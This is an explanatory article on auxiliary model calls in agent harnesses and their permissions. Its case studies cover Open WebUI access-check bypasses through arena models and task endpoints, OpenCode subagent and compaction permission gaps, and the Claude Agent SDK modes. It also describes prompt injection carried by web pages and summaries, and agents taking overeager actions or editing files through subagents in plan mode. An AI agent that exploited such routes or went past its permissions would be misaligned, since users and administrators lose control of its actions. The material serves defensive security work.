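# Auxiliary model calls in agent systems and the permissions they carry

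## What auxiliary model calls are and what authority they hold

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as reading files, running commands and changing code. The model itself only turns text into text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, does everything else. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and examines the source code of eleven coding agents to see what a harness contains. All eleven had to address the same seven matters, including how the model gets its tools, what happens when the conversation grows too long, and which actions need permission.

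Auxiliary model calls are calls that a harness makes for its own housekeeping, such as titling a session or summarizing a long web page, rather than to do the user's work. They run in the same program as the calls that do that work and often read the same text, but the rules the user set for the agent do not always apply to them. They are also sometimes given the agent's powers without needing them.

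### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool and a command that lists a folder. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies without a tool call. One user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. These repeated model calls make up the main loop.

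The model produces a request, and a part of the harness called the dispatcher executes it, so the model never accesses a file directly. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) lists dispatching as one of the basic jobs of a harness, along with building the prompt, receiving results and deciding whether to continue. Every effect on the outside world has to pass through the dispatcher, so it is the natural place for a check.

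The dispatcher checks each proposed call against the permission policy, the set of rules that allow an action, deny it or hold it for a person's approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness checks the deny rules first, then the rules that require asking the user, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. A deny rule that names a whole tool hides the tool from the model, while a rule against particular commands leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls. Anthropic states that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts but do not change what the harness permits.

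That difference matters because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. Anyone who can write a web page, a bug report or a code comment can put such text in front of an agent. Training helps a good deal. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since replaced, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that protection inside the model will never be complete and cannot be the only defense.

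### One session and its five auxiliary calls

Suppose a user opens a coding agent in a project folder. The policy lets the agent read and edit the project's files and run its test suite. Any other shell command needs approval, and the user's company permits only two models, both from one provider. The user asks the agent to read the migration page for their date library, at a URL they provide, and fix the bug in the invoice code. The main loop will do that work, and the harness will make five other model calls alongside it.

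One auxiliary model call generates a title for the conversation. The harness sends the user's message to a model with an instruction to name the conversation in a few words, and the model returns something like "Fix invoice date bug". Only the user reads the title, in a list of past sessions. The reply usually has to follow a strict format. Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface for language models, reads the title from a small structured object. If the reply doesn't contain one, the chat is named after its first message, according to Open WebUI's *Task Models*.

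Next the harness makes a call to pick a handler, the model or specialised agent that will take the request. The call takes the message and a list of candidates and returns one name. A few lines of ordinary code then read the name and start the handler. Google's Gemini CLI has a routing service of this sort. Barbaste and colleagues found that it sends each request to one of several Gemini models through a chain of strategies, three of which are classifiers. In the example session, the candidates are an agent that can only answer questions and an agent that can edit code, and the call returns the name of the editing agent.

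The main loop now proposes to fetch the migration page. For most pages in Claude Code, the main model sends a question about the page to a separate model call, which reads the page and returns a short answer. The main model works from that answer instead of the full text. The separate call therefore reads text written by a stranger, and its output goes to a model that can edit files. Anthropic documents that in some set-ups a built-in helper agent reads the page instead of a single call. This helper is a spawned session, which is an agent run that another agent run started and that has its own context. The user's rules about web fetching still apply to the pages it fetches.

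Once it has the answer, the main loop edits the invoice code and proposes a shell command to install a newer version of the library. The policy requires approval for that command, and many harnesses now use a model instead of a person to decide. An approval model is an auxiliary call whose verdict lets a proposed action run or blocks it. It receives the command and some account of the session so far, then returns a yes or no that the dispatcher acts on. Codex CLI has a reviewer called Guardian that works from a condensed transcript and the exact planned action. It must answer in a strict format, and the harness treats a late or malformed verdict as a refusal. In Claude Code, Anthropic has made auto mode, in which a classifier model does the review, the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions. Anthropic justifies the change partly by reporting, in *Auto mode is now the default in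 Claude Code*, that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, but a person who approves prompts that often may have stopped reading them.

By this time the history is long. A model can take in only a limited amount of text in one call, known as its context window, so the harness compresses the history. Bolin writes that in an early version of Codex, the harness sent the conversation to the model with instructions to summarize it, and the summary then replaced the conversation in later turns. Seven of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied trigger such a summary automatically when the history passes a threshold, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found some form of compression in all five harnesses it compared. The summarizing call receives the whole history, including the user's request, the contents of files, the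 answer about the web page and the output of commands. The main model reads the summary at every later step and no longer has the original to compare it with. In the example, the main model runs the tests, sees them pass and reports the fix.

Working harnesses make other auxiliary calls besides these five kinds. Nous Research's Hermes Agent, for example, also has slots for image analysis and for matching a request to stored skills.

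### Four parts of authority

Authority here means everything a call can cause. People who review an agent's permissions tend to look only at its tools, so they miss most of what an auxiliary call can do.

The most obvious part of a call's authority is the tools it can use. The main loop in the session can edit files and run commands, while the title call needs no tools. A tool described in a call's prompt may still not run when the call requests it. For example, Claude Code has a tool that lets the model end a conversation. Some background tasks see this tool because they share the main conversation's tool list, but Anthropic notes that calling it from those tasks does not end the conversation. Whether a call has a tool therefore depends on what the dispatcher would do with the call's request to use it.

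Each call also goes to a model provider, under some account, with a key that the harness holds. The title call in the session may be trivial, but it still costs money and has to go to one of the two models the company permits. Claude Code's page-reading helper normally runs on a small model. If an organisation's list of permitted models excludes that model, the helper uses the model of the conversation that started it, so the restriction applies to the helper too.

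Auxiliary calls can also expose data. While tracing the bug, the main loop opened a configuration file that contained a database password. The password is now in the history, and the compression call receives the whole history. If the harness uses a different provider for compression to save money, the password goes to a company the user may never have heard of. A rule about tools would not have prevented this, because no tool call was involved in sending the password.

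The last part is the decisions that a harness bases on a call's output. The approval model in the session has no tools, but its "yes" causes the installation command to run. The risk of relying on that answer depends on how often it is wrong. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent takes initiative the user did not intend, before they execute. That is useful protection, but about one in six such actions still gets through.

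### Three ways things go wrong

*Escape* happens when a call runs outside a restriction that applied to the call or session that started it. If the title call in the example goes to a model that the company does not permit, it has escaped, even if the title is harmless. The likely cause is that someone wrote a check for one route and never added it to another, and an auxiliary call is usually a less conspicuous route. Ordinary tools have the same problem. The University of Vermont notes in its guidance on Claude Code that the agent's file tools and its shell both reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Codex has a related gap by design. Its sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

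The opposite problem is *over-inheritance*, in which a call receives all of its parent's authority although its job needs little or none of it. If the compression call has the editing and shell tools attached, and the dispatcher would execute its requests, then injected text anywhere in the history has a second chance to trigger a command, even though the call only needs to produce a summary.

There is also a financial reason for a compression call to keep its parent's tools. Providers charge less and respond faster when a prompt begins exactly like an earlier one, because they can reuse the earlier computation, and Bolin explains that the list of tools must be identical for this to work. Barbaste and colleagues describe a compression routine in the French company Mistral's coding agent that tries a cache-friendly summary and falls back to a dedicated summarizer without tools, which suggests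 that the first attempt does carry them. A harness can keep the saving without sacrificing safety by leaving the tool descriptions in the prompt and having the dispatcher refuse every tool request from that call. This is a form of attenuation, which means passing on authority in reduced form and never enlarging it.

Escape and over-inheritance are hard to fix together because a crude fix for one tends to cause the other. An auxiliary call that inherits its parent's full configuration is bound by the parent's restrictions but also has all its tools. A fresh configuration removes the tools but may also remove the restrictions. The call needs the restrictions without the tools, which is hard to specify when a harness stores both in one settings object.

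*Over-trusted output* is output that the harness or the main model trusts more than its inputs warrant. Suppose the migration page, written by a stranger, tells readers to delete their old test files before upgrading. In the full history, that instruction appears inside a tool result from a web address, so the harness and the model have some chance of treating it accordingly. After compression, it may appear as a next step alongside the user's own requests, with no trace of where it came from. A reputable source does not help much either, as Anthropic warns that a connector can pass an audit and still deliver a poisoned document. One remedy is a provenance label, a record kept by the harness of where a piece of text came from and how far to trust it. The label has to survive the auxiliary call, but a plain-text summary does not carry one.

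This is also why removing a call's tools does not make it harmless. The call that summarizes a page has no tools, but the main model that acts on the summary does, and whoever wrote the page can try to use them through the summary. Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A call's output can also leak data. Open WebUI uses a background call to turn a user's message into a web search query. If the reply does not have the expected structure, Open WebUI sends the whole reply, word for word, to a search engine as the query.

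Restricting a model call's output to fixed options roughly limits the damage it can do, while a free-text summary has no comparable limit. A call that must choose a handler from a fixed list can do no worse than choose the most dangerous one, so the list deserves more scrutiny than the call. An approval model can return only yes or no, so the most harm it can do is approve the most dangerous command anyone can submit to it.

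### Why these calls escape notice

Auxiliary calls often run on a cheaper model. Open WebUI tells administrators to choose a small, fast model without extended reasoning for background work, and calls this the most valuable change they can make there. The advice is sensible for generating titles but harder to justify for a call that reads hostile text, because the resistance figures that companies publish are usually for their large models. The 0.1% figure for Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't show how the small model that reads the web page would perform.

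Users mostly do not see auxiliary model calls. A session title looks like part of the interface. When Claude Code's helper fetches a page, the terminal shows the size of what arrived. Whichever way Claude Code fetches a page, the user has to press a key to see the main model's question and the answer it received. A changed verdict or a skewed summary is even less visible on the screen.

Auxiliary calls also tend to have their own code path, which a developer may have added long after the permission checks and for a purpose that didn't seem to need them. In Open WebUI, administrators can install filters that log, redact or rewrite chat messages. According to its documentation, background calls do not run these filters. An administrator who installs a filter to strip customer names and tests it by chatting will see it work on every message, but the request to generate the chat's title will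 be sent without running it.

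## Open WebUI: background task endpoints that skipped the model access check

Open WebUI is a self-hosted chat interface. An administrator connects the organisation's server to model providers and stores the account keys on it. Users log in and pick a model, and the server uses the stored key to forward their messages to the provider. The administrator can restrict a model to certain users or groups, for example because it is expensive or meant for one team.

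From version 0.8.12 until version 0.10.0, a user whom the administrator had barred from a model could still get text from it through the part of the server that handles background work. The public catalogue of software flaws lists this flaw as CVE-2026-59225. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3601* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, reproduces the original report with the reporter's tests. This is a case of escape because the restriction applied to the user's chats but not to auxiliary calls made on the user's behalf.

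### Task endpoints and arena models

An endpoint is an address on a server that accepts one kind of request. Open WebUI has separate endpoints for different kinds of background call. owui_client's *tasks*, the reference for a Python library that sends requests to Open WebUI, lists eight of them. Seven produce chat titles, tags, follow-up questions, search queries, autocomplete text, image prompts and emoji. The eighth merges several models' answers to a question into one. Each request includes the name of the model to use.

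The merging endpoint matters most because a caller can use it in place of an ordinary chat. The caller writes the question, supplies the answers to merge and gets the model's whole reply. A generated title is only a few words long, which is little use to someone who wants to work with an expensive model.

The model named in a request can be an arena model, an entry in the model list that sends each message to a real model chosen at random from a pool. People use arena models to compare models without knowing which one they are rating. According to Open WebUI's *Evaluation*, the feature is off by default, and each arena has its own access settings.

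An administrator can list the models to include in the arena's pool, list the models to exclude, or list nothing, in which case the arena draws from every model on the server. With an exclusion list or an empty list, a restricted model can enter the pool without anyone choosing it. For example, if an arena excludes two models and an administrator later connects a new restricted model, the new model joins the pool automatically.

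### Two routes into one function

Chat requests and task requests both go through the same function, which checks whether the user may use the model named in the request and then forwards the request to the provider. The function accepts an internal flag that turns the check off, so that the server doesn't repeat a check it has already made. The two routes differ in when the server replaces the arena's name with the name of a real model. The table follows a request from a user who may use the arena but not the restricted model drawn from it.

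| Step | Chat route | Task route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request arrives and names the arena. | The request arrives and names the arena. |
| 2 | A preparation step draws a model from the pool and puts its name in the request. | The route skips the preparation step and calls the completion function directly. |
| 3 | The completion function checks the user's right to the drawn model. | The completion function checks the user's right to the arena. |
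| 4 | The check fails and the request stops. | The check passes. The function draws a model, puts its name in the request and calls itself with the bypass flag set. |
| 5 | Nothing reaches the provider. | The second run skips the check and sends the request to the restricted model with the organisation's key. |

The function's access check worked correctly on both routes. On the task route, however, it ran too early, while the request still named the arena, and the flag then prevented a second check on the model that would answer.

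A copy of the function on Hugging Face predates the affected versions and already has the steps in this order, so the flawed branch is probably older than the affected range suggests. OSV describes the branch as a fallback, which would fit a history in which the chat route later gained its own preparation step and the old branch kept handling everything else.

The reporter tested the order of the steps without a running server. The test loaded Open WebUI's task code and replaced the access check and the provider connection with stand-ins that logged each call. The code refused a task request that named the restricted model directly. It also refused a chat request after the preparation step had put the restricted model's name in it. A task request that named the arena instead reached the provider stand-in with the restricted model's name in it and the flag set. The log of access checks had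 no entry for the restricted model.

The task endpoints refused direct requests for a forbidden model, which may help explain why nobody noticed the gap earlier. A developer who ran the obvious test, requesting such a model by name, would have seen a refusal and concluded that the endpoints were safe.

### What was at stake

The flaw only gave users access to a model, and did not let them run code, use tools or take over the server. Of the four parts of authority, it concerned only the models and credentials that a call can use. OSV lists the consequences as unauthorised use of paid or internal models on the administrator's key, extra cost, and exposure of how a restricted model behaves.

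An installation was exposed only if a user had an ordinary account on the server and permission to use an arena, and the arena's pool contained a model that the user was not allowed to use. Arenas are off by default, so many installations were never exposed.

The reporter anticipated the objection that this was a configuration mistake, and replied convincingly that the chat route refuses the same user the same model from the same arena. An administrator might have a sensible reason to share an arena with the whole company, such as a blind comparison that includes an unreleased model, and doing so arguably shares the models in it. A product could reasonably treat access to an arena as access to its models, but it would have to do so on every route, and Open WebUI's chat route did not.

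The published severity score is 5.4 out of 10, which counts as medium. The reporter had proposed 7.6, mainly because they rated the loss of confidentiality higher. *CVE-2026-59225* (2026), a page from the cloud security company Wiz, gives the score from the US government's vulnerability database as 6.3.

The fix adds a single access check after the function selects a model from the pool. The function now checks whether the user may access that model before it calls itself with the flag set. According to Wiz, the developers merged the change on 16 June 2026 and released it in version 0.10.0 on 29 June. NVD, the government database, published its entry, *CVE-2026-59225 Detail* (2026), on 9 July.

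The reporter also suggested that arenas with an exclusion list or an empty list should draw only from models the user is allowed to use. With the check alone, a request fails whenever the arena draws a restricted model, and this change would prevent those failures in these arenas. The check would still be needed because an administrator can put a restricted model on an inclusion list.

### Three related flaws

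Researchers found three other ways around the same restriction in 2026, and two of them did not involve auxiliary calls or wrappers at all.

CVE-2026-45365 concerned the bypass flag itself. The functions that send requests to providers also served as endpoints, so outside programs could call them directly. The flag was one of their parameters, and Open WebUI's web framework lets a caller set such parameters in the request URL. Any logged-in user could therefore turn off the access check. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2758* (2026), the developers released a fix in version 0.8.11, one day after the vulnerability was reported. The functions now read the flag from a record that only the server's code can write to.

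That repair settled who could set the flag, but not whether the server's own code set it correctly. According to the advisory, the flag is justified because the server uses it for models the user is already authorised to use. CVE-2026-59225 later showed that this was untrue for arenas.

CVE-2026-44555 involved custom models, which Open WebUI users can build on top of an existing base model, for example to create an assistant with its own instructions. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44555* (2026), the server checked the user's right to the custom model but not to the base model behind it. It also let users name any base model when they created or imported a custom one, so anyone with the default permission to create models could build a wrapper around a restricted model. This made the flaw easier to exploit than the arena flaw, which required a wrapper that an administrator had already set up.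 Version 0.9.0 fixed the custom model flaw by checking the base model too, but the arena branch still lacked an equivalent check, and every release from 0.9.0 to 0.9.6 had the arena flaw.

CVE-2026-44556 involved an endpoint that lacked the model access check. Open WebUI's *open-webui 0.8.1* (2026), the release notes for a February version, announced the endpoint, which handles a newer request format called the Responses API. It forwarded each request to whichever provider offered the named model. Corgea's *Open WebUI's responses passthrough endpoint lacks access control authorization* explains that the endpoint checked only that the user was logged in, while the chat endpoint also checked ownership, group membership and individual grants. Because the new endpoint passed requests straight through, it did not expose the instructions or documents attached to custom models. Rapid7, another security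 company, lists 0.9.0 as the fixed version.

The severity scores are a poor guide to how these flaws compare. CVE-2026-45365 has a score of 5.4, CVE-2026-44555 has 7.6 and CVE-2026-44556 has 7.1. All four flaws, including the one in the task endpoints, have the same exploitability ratings, so the scores differ only because of how the raters judged the harm. CVE-2026-44555 received exactly the ratings that the reporter of CVE-2026-59225 proposed unsuccessfully, although both flaws let a user reach a restricted model through a wrapper at the organisation's expense.

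### Where the check belongs

When each route has its own access check, a new route is unprotected unless its developer adds the check there too. The developer of the Responses endpoint had to remember that the chat endpoint checked model rights and write the same check. Open WebUI had a similar problem in its routes for listing and stopping answers in progress. Corgea's *CVE-2026-45399* reports that before version 0.9.0, a user could list and stop other people's answers, although a neighbouring route already checked who owned the chat.

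Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the usual advice, which is to put the check in a function that every call must pass through. This would have prevented CVE-2026-44556, because the new endpoint could not have reached a provider without running the check, but it is not enough to prevent the other three flaws. In the task-endpoint case, a shared function already ran the check on every task request, but the check failed because the function changed the model's name afterwards. CVE-2026-44555 has much the same cause, since the server checked the name of the custom model and then used a different one. In CVE-2026-45365, the check was in the right place but a user could turn it off.

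The server therefore has to check access after the last step that can change which model will answer, immediately before it sends the request to the provider. At that point the function has the real model's name and the user's identity, and it doesn't matter whether the request came from a chat, a title call or a merging call. The function should also have no general off switch. Open WebUI's bypass flag indicated that some check had already happened, but not which model it had covered. If repeated checks are too slow, the server can store the fact that a particular user may use a particular model, and check again when the model changes.

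A strict rule of this kind can break auxiliary calls. An administrator who gives background work to a small model, as Open WebUI advises, may not want that model to appear in users' chat lists. If the final check uses only the user's own rights, the title call fails. Developers who run into this are likely to add a bypass, because the call runs on the administrator's authority, not the user's. A narrower exception would cover one named model for one named task, such as titles. It should not extend to the merging endpoint, where the user writes the prompt and reads the whole reply.

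Open WebUI probably has more flaws than these four, because the project leaves security fixes out of its release notes until it has published the advisories. Releasebot's *Open WebUI Release Notes* (2026), a collection of those notes, shows that version 0.13.0 of 3 November 2026 contained more such fixes. That version also added a new source of model calls by letting a model hand parts of its work to sub-agents that run on other models. Earlier sub-agents always ran on their parent's model. According to the notes, the parent model can choose only among configured models that the user can access. This restriction is right if the server applies it to the model that finally does the work, even when the configured choice is an arena or a custom model built on another one.

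## OpenCode: separate permissions for titles, summaries and compaction

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with models from many providers. Its harness assigns auxiliary jobs to separate named agents. One writes session titles, one writes summaries, and one handles compaction, OpenCode's word for compressing a long history. Each has a policy in the same permission system as the agent that edits code, so a user can look up what it is allowed to do. This is better than a background call with no stated policy, but the way OpenCode combines its rules removes some of this benefit.

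OpenCode is now in its second major version, and version 1 has begun offering its users the upgrade, according to OpenCode's *Changelog*.

### How OpenCode orders its rules

According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, each rule has three fields. The action is a kind of tool use, such as `shell` or `edit`. The resource is what the tool would act on, such as a command or a file path. The effect is allow, deny or ask, and "ask" holds the action for the user's approval.

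When an agent proposes an action, the harness checks an ordered list of rules and applies the last one that matches. Every agent's list starts with the same base policy, which allows everything but requires the user's approval before the agent reads `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords and keys. The rules OpenCode ships for that agent come next, followed by the user's rules for all agents, and finally the user's rules for that agent.

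Unlike in Claude Code, a narrow allow rule in OpenCode can make an exception to a broad deny rule, as long as the allow rule comes later.

The table gives the agents that OpenCode ships. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts, in a spawned session.

| Agent | Job | What OpenCode adds to the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| build | Default coding agent | Allows questions to the user |
| plan | Explores and plans before the code changes | Allows questions; denies edits except to files in OpenCode's plan folder |
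| general | Subagent for research and multi-step work | Denies questions and starting subagents |
| explore | Subagent for searching and reading | Denies everything except shell commands, reading, file and text searches, web fetches, web searches and outside directories; asks before reading `.env` files |
| title | Names sessions | Denies all actions |
| summary | Writes summaries | Denies all actions |
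| compaction | Compresses the history | Nothing: keeps the base policy |

The plan and explore agents can't use the editing tools on project code, but both may run shell commands, which can change files. The base policy also lets agents work outside the project folder without asking.

### A global rule that allows shell commands

Suppose a user is tired of prompts and adds one global rule that allows every shell command. The harness then reaches these results for a proposed shell command:

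| Rules, in order | Title agent | Compaction agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Allow | Allow |
| OpenCode's rules for the agent | Deny | No rule |
| User's global rule | Allow | Allow |
| Result | Allow | Allow |

The user's rule therefore overrides the title agent's denial of shell commands. The agent's other denials remain because the new rule matches only shell commands. OpenCode documents that later global and agent rules override the shipped defaults, but a user who writes such a rule is thinking about the main loop and may not know that a title agent exists.

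Cautious rules that make the build agent safer can also make the title agent less restricted. For example, a common set-up suggested by OpenCode asks before running shell commands, allows two harmless Git commands and blocks `git push`. For the title agent, this replaces "deny" with "ask" for most commands and allows the two Git commands.

The global rule changes nothing for compaction, because the base policy already allowed shell commands. A global denial would also apply to compaction, so compaction could not be used to get around it. A denial set only for the build agent would not apply to compaction, even though compaction reads the build agent's history. For example, if a user blocks `git push` only for the build agent, the compaction agent's permissions still allow it.

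A user can restore the title agent's denial by adding a deny rule for it, since OpenCode applies rules for a single agent last. OpenCode also has "policies", which run after all the rules and saved approvals and can only change an "allow" or "ask" to a "deny". Writing titles and summaries has no obvious need for exceptions, so the developers could enforce the built-in denials for both in the same way, so that no user rule could override them by accident.

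OpenCode doesn't document whether it sends the title agent any tools. If it sends none and ignores any tool calls the model returns, the reopened permission has no effect.

### Whether compaction gets any tools

*opencode 上下文压缩(Compaction)机制*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of the source code, shows that version 1 of OpenCode passed an empty set of tools to the compaction call. KnutZuidema (2026), a contributor, reported in March that requests sent to Amazon's Bedrock service through the LiteLLM gateway failed if the history contained tool calls but the request had no tool list. OpenCode had added a dummy tool to get around this, but the model sometimes called it instead of writing the summary, which left the agent without a memory of its earlier work. KnutZuidema proposed a corrected dummy tool and an instruction not to call any tools.

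Version 2 began with the same restriction. According to an early edition of OpenCode's *Compaction*, the harness disabled tools for the summary call. In an early edition of OpenCode's *Permissions*, the hidden maintenance agents were also denied every action, so compaction had two protections. In the current documentation, compaction has the base policy, and *Compaction* no longer mentions disabling tools.

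The documentation does not establish whether the current version gives the compaction call any tools, or whether the dispatcher would carry out a tool request from that call. The best clue is indirect and comes from prompt caching.

### Prompt caching as a reason to keep tools attached

Prompt caching lets a provider reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins the same way as a previous one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, a change anywhere in the prompt forces the provider to reprocess everything after it, and tool definitions sit near the front, before the project's instructions and the conversation. Any change to the tool list, even removing one tool, can therefore force the provider to reprocess the entire conversation.

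The loss is largest at compaction, when the conversation is at its longest. Claude Code avoids it by sending the same system prompt, tools and history, then adding a request for a summary at the end. While the saved computation is still available, the call costs a fraction of the usual price for its length. Willison (2026) quotes a Claude Code engineer who describes building the whole harness around prompt caching, with alerts when the share of reused computation falls too low.

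OpenCode's developers say they send the full conversation to the compaction call because of caching. They do not say why the call keeps the base policy, but caching could explain that too. In version 2, denying the `execute` action removes a group of tools from the agent. If other denials work similarly, a policy that denied everything would change the tool list and lose the cached computation. Keeping the real tools would also avoid the provider error that KnutZuidema described, without requiring a dummy tool.

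If caching is the reason, the compaction prompt probably includes the tool definitions. OpenCode could still have the dispatcher reject every tool request from the compaction call. Similarly, Claude Code's usual set-up lets a user deny a whole tool without changing the definitions in the prompt.

The risk of the base policy depends on whether the dispatcher carries out compaction's requests. If it does, text injected into the history could trigger a command, because the policy allows shell commands and edits without asking the user. The user might not notice, since the harness has written the summary in the background while the user keeps working since version 2.3.1, according to OpenCode's changelog.

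The caching argument also doesn't apply to every compaction call. OpenCode lets users choose a different model for compaction, and each model has its own cache, at least at Anthropic. A different model has to process the whole history from the beginning, so attaching the main model's tools saves nothing. The same is true after a long break, when the provider has discarded the saved computation.

### Repairs to what subagents inherit

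Subagents do the user's work, so they aren't housekeeping calls, but they raise the same question of what a call should receive from the call that started it. Contributors corrected how version 1 handled this several times in 2026.

The most serious problem was that the agent in plan mode, which could not edit files, could start a subagent that could. According to a test file in OpenCode's code, the harness passed on the restrictions attached to the parent's session, but that list was empty because the ban on edits belonged to the plan agent. The test now also passes the parent agent to the function that builds the child's rules, and requires that neither the general subagent nor a custom one with default permissions can edit.

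In March, BYK (2026) had proposed a fix for a related gap. A subagent started in plan mode could ask to leave it, and if the user accidentally confirmed, the session would switch to the build agent too early.

Copying every denial from parent to child would break some users' setups, in which a controller agent may only start an executor. The controller's denials are there to divide the work, and an executor that inherited them could not read files or run commands, which is its job. The same test file therefore checks that the executor keeps its own permissions. A denial attached to the parent's session, however, still overrides the child's permissions.

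These requirements conflict when the parent agent denies edits and the child allows them. OrShmuel22 (2026) reported in May that such a parent still could not start a subagent able to edit files, even after an earlier repair. The proposed solution was to check whether the subagent's own settings declare the permission. That would help the parent, but it could also let a custom editing subagent change files in plan mode. Both cases involve the same pair of rules, and the harness has no record of whether the parent's denial was meant to limit the whole task or only the parent's role.

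Subagents lost inherited allowances for a simpler reason. If a user approved a directory outside the project for the parent, the subagent would still ask for permission. remorses (2026), in *fix(session): merge per-call tool rules into session permission*, found that the harness created the child session with the right inherited rules, then replaced them with two new rules that denied starting further subagents and writing to the task list. The fix, which OpenCode merged on 8 June, adds the new rules after the inherited ones instead. The new rules still take effect because the last matching rule applies.

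Overwriting the list could also have removed an inherited denial, although in the reported case it removed an allowance. The plan-mode tests would not have caught the overwrite, because they check the rules that one function produces, not the rules in force when the child runs. The test that remorses added starts a real subagent through the normal route. Open WebUI's arena flaw was similar in that the access check was correct but a later step changed what it had checked.

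### Why denials and allowances pass on differently

A denial that limits a task has to apply to every call the task triggers. Otherwise an agent can get around it by delegating, as the plan agent could. Allowances should be passed on more selectively. A build agent may edit files, but a subagent that only reviews its work doesn't need to, so copying the permission would be over-inheritance. Losing a denial is also more serious than losing an allowance, because it can let an agent change files against the user's wishes, while a lost allowance usually means one more permission prompt.

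To be safe, a child should be able to do something only if its own policy and the limits on the task both allow it. OpenCode's ordered list handles denials well, because adding a parent's denial to the end of the child's rules can only narrow them, but adding a parent's allowance there can override a denial in the child's own policy. Version 1 mostly avoided this problem. According to *5.2c Agent Permissions & Security*, a lesson in an online course about OpenCode, the child inherited the parent session's denials and its rules about outside directories, but not the parent agent's "allow" or "ask" rules. The child could therefore inherit approval for an outside directory, but this exception is fairly limited because OpenCode separately checks permission to read or edit files there.

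Version 2 has a simpler rule. According to OpenCode's *Agents*, the parent's permissions control which subagents it may start, and each subagent then uses its own permissions. The user's global rules apply to both, but plan mode's ban on edits applies only to the plan agent. The base policy lets that agent start subagents, and the general subagent may edit files. Unless version 2's code contains a check that the documentation omits, the plan agent can therefore edit files through a subagent, a gap that the developers closed in version 1. A user who relies on plan mode should deny the plan agent permission to start the general subagent and any custom subagent that can edit.

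### Permission modes in the Claude Agent SDK

The Claude Agent SDK is Anthropic's library for building agents on Claude Code's harness. Besides rules for particular tools, it has permission modes, which set how a whole session handles calls that no deny or ask rule has caught. In the default mode, a rule, a person or the developer's own code must approve any call that needs approval. The `dontAsk` mode refuses any call that would otherwise prompt for approval. `acceptEdits` approves file edits in the working folder, `auto` has a model review actions, and `bypassPermissions` approves almost everything.

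A subagent inherits plan mode from the main session even if its own definition specifies `acceptEdits`. Anthropic's stated reason is that delegating work to a subagent should not bypass the review of the plan. OpenCode had to add the same protection to version 1. An earlier version of Anthropic's warning about inheritance listed three other modes but not plan mode.

Every subagent also inherits those three modes, `acceptEdits`, `auto` and `bypassPermissions`. This design passes on too much permission, because a developer cannot put a subagent in a stricter mode when the main session runs in `bypassPermissions`. Anthropic warns that subagents may have different instructions and behave with less constraint than the main agent, and that inheriting this mode gives them full access to the system.

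When the main session is in the default mode or `dontAsk`, a subagent runs in the mode its definition sets, except that the harness never accepts `bypassPermissions` from a definition and accepts `auto` only where that mode is available. A subagent can still have more freedom than its parent. For example, the harness may refuse file edits from a main session in `dontAsk` mode but let a subagent in `acceptEdits` mode make them without a prompt. The developer chose both settings, so this isn't a flaw in the same sense as OpenCode's plan-mode bug, but the subagent's permissions still aren't limited to its parent's.

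Deny rules are a firmer limit, because the harness checks them before it considers the mode, and they hold even in `bypassPermissions`. That mode also approves calls to tools outside a subagent's list of allowed tools, so a developer who wants to keep the subagent from using a tool should deny it explicitly. Anthropic's built-in subagents each inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, and most get a smaller set of tools.

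## OpenClaw: helper runs and spawned sessions

OpenClaw is an agent that runs code for people who message it through a chat service such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. It runs on a small coding agent called Pi (Ronacher, 2026, *Pi*). According to OpenClaw's *Pi integration architecture*, OpenClaw embeds Pi in its own server, the gateway, and adds tools for sending messages, controlling a browser, scheduling jobs and managing other sessions.

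An OpenClaw agent can start model runs in many ways, and during 2026 OpenClaw's developers published several advisories about restrictions that were not applied to the new run. Those advisories do not mention the call that names a saved session, but that call shows how much a helper can receive by default.

### The call that names a saved session

When a user types `/new` or `/reset` to start a new session, OpenClaw saves the end of the old one, by default the last 15 messages, to a file in the agent's workspace. According to a February 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Session Memory Hook*, OpenClaw named the file by sending the conversation to the user's configured model, which returned a short description such as `vendor-pitch` or `bug-fix`. Like titling a chat, this task needs no tools. If no model was available, OpenClaw used the time of day.

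An April 2026 test in OpenClaw's code shows that the harness made this call through `runEmbeddedPiAgent`, which is also the main entry point for the agent's ordinary work. The test replaces that function with a stand-in that returns a fixed name, then checks that the naming code called the stand-in exactly once. It also replaces the functions that look up the default agent, its workspace and its preferred model, which suggests that the naming call ran as the default agent in that agent's own workspace.

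The embedded runner creates a session and builds a tool list, starting with Pi's tools for reading, writing and editing files and running shell commands. It replaces the shell tool with OpenClaw's own version and adapts the file tools to work inside a sandbox. Then it adds OpenClaw's tools and any that belong to the chat service, and filters the list by the policies for the profile, provider, agent, group and sandbox. It also writes a long system prompt about tools, safety, skills and the workspace. Finally, it runs the full agent loop, executing any tool calls the model returns. A naming job that goes through this runner is a complete agent run unless the caller asks for less.

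The runner has a `disableTools` option that lets a caller turn tools off, and the `llm-task` helper uses it. OpenClaw's *LLM task* describes this helper as an optional plugin that runs a single model step in a workflow and returns structured data. In a republished copy of OpenClaw's code, `llm-task` calls the runner with `disableTools` set to true, and a test in another copy fails if the setting is missing.

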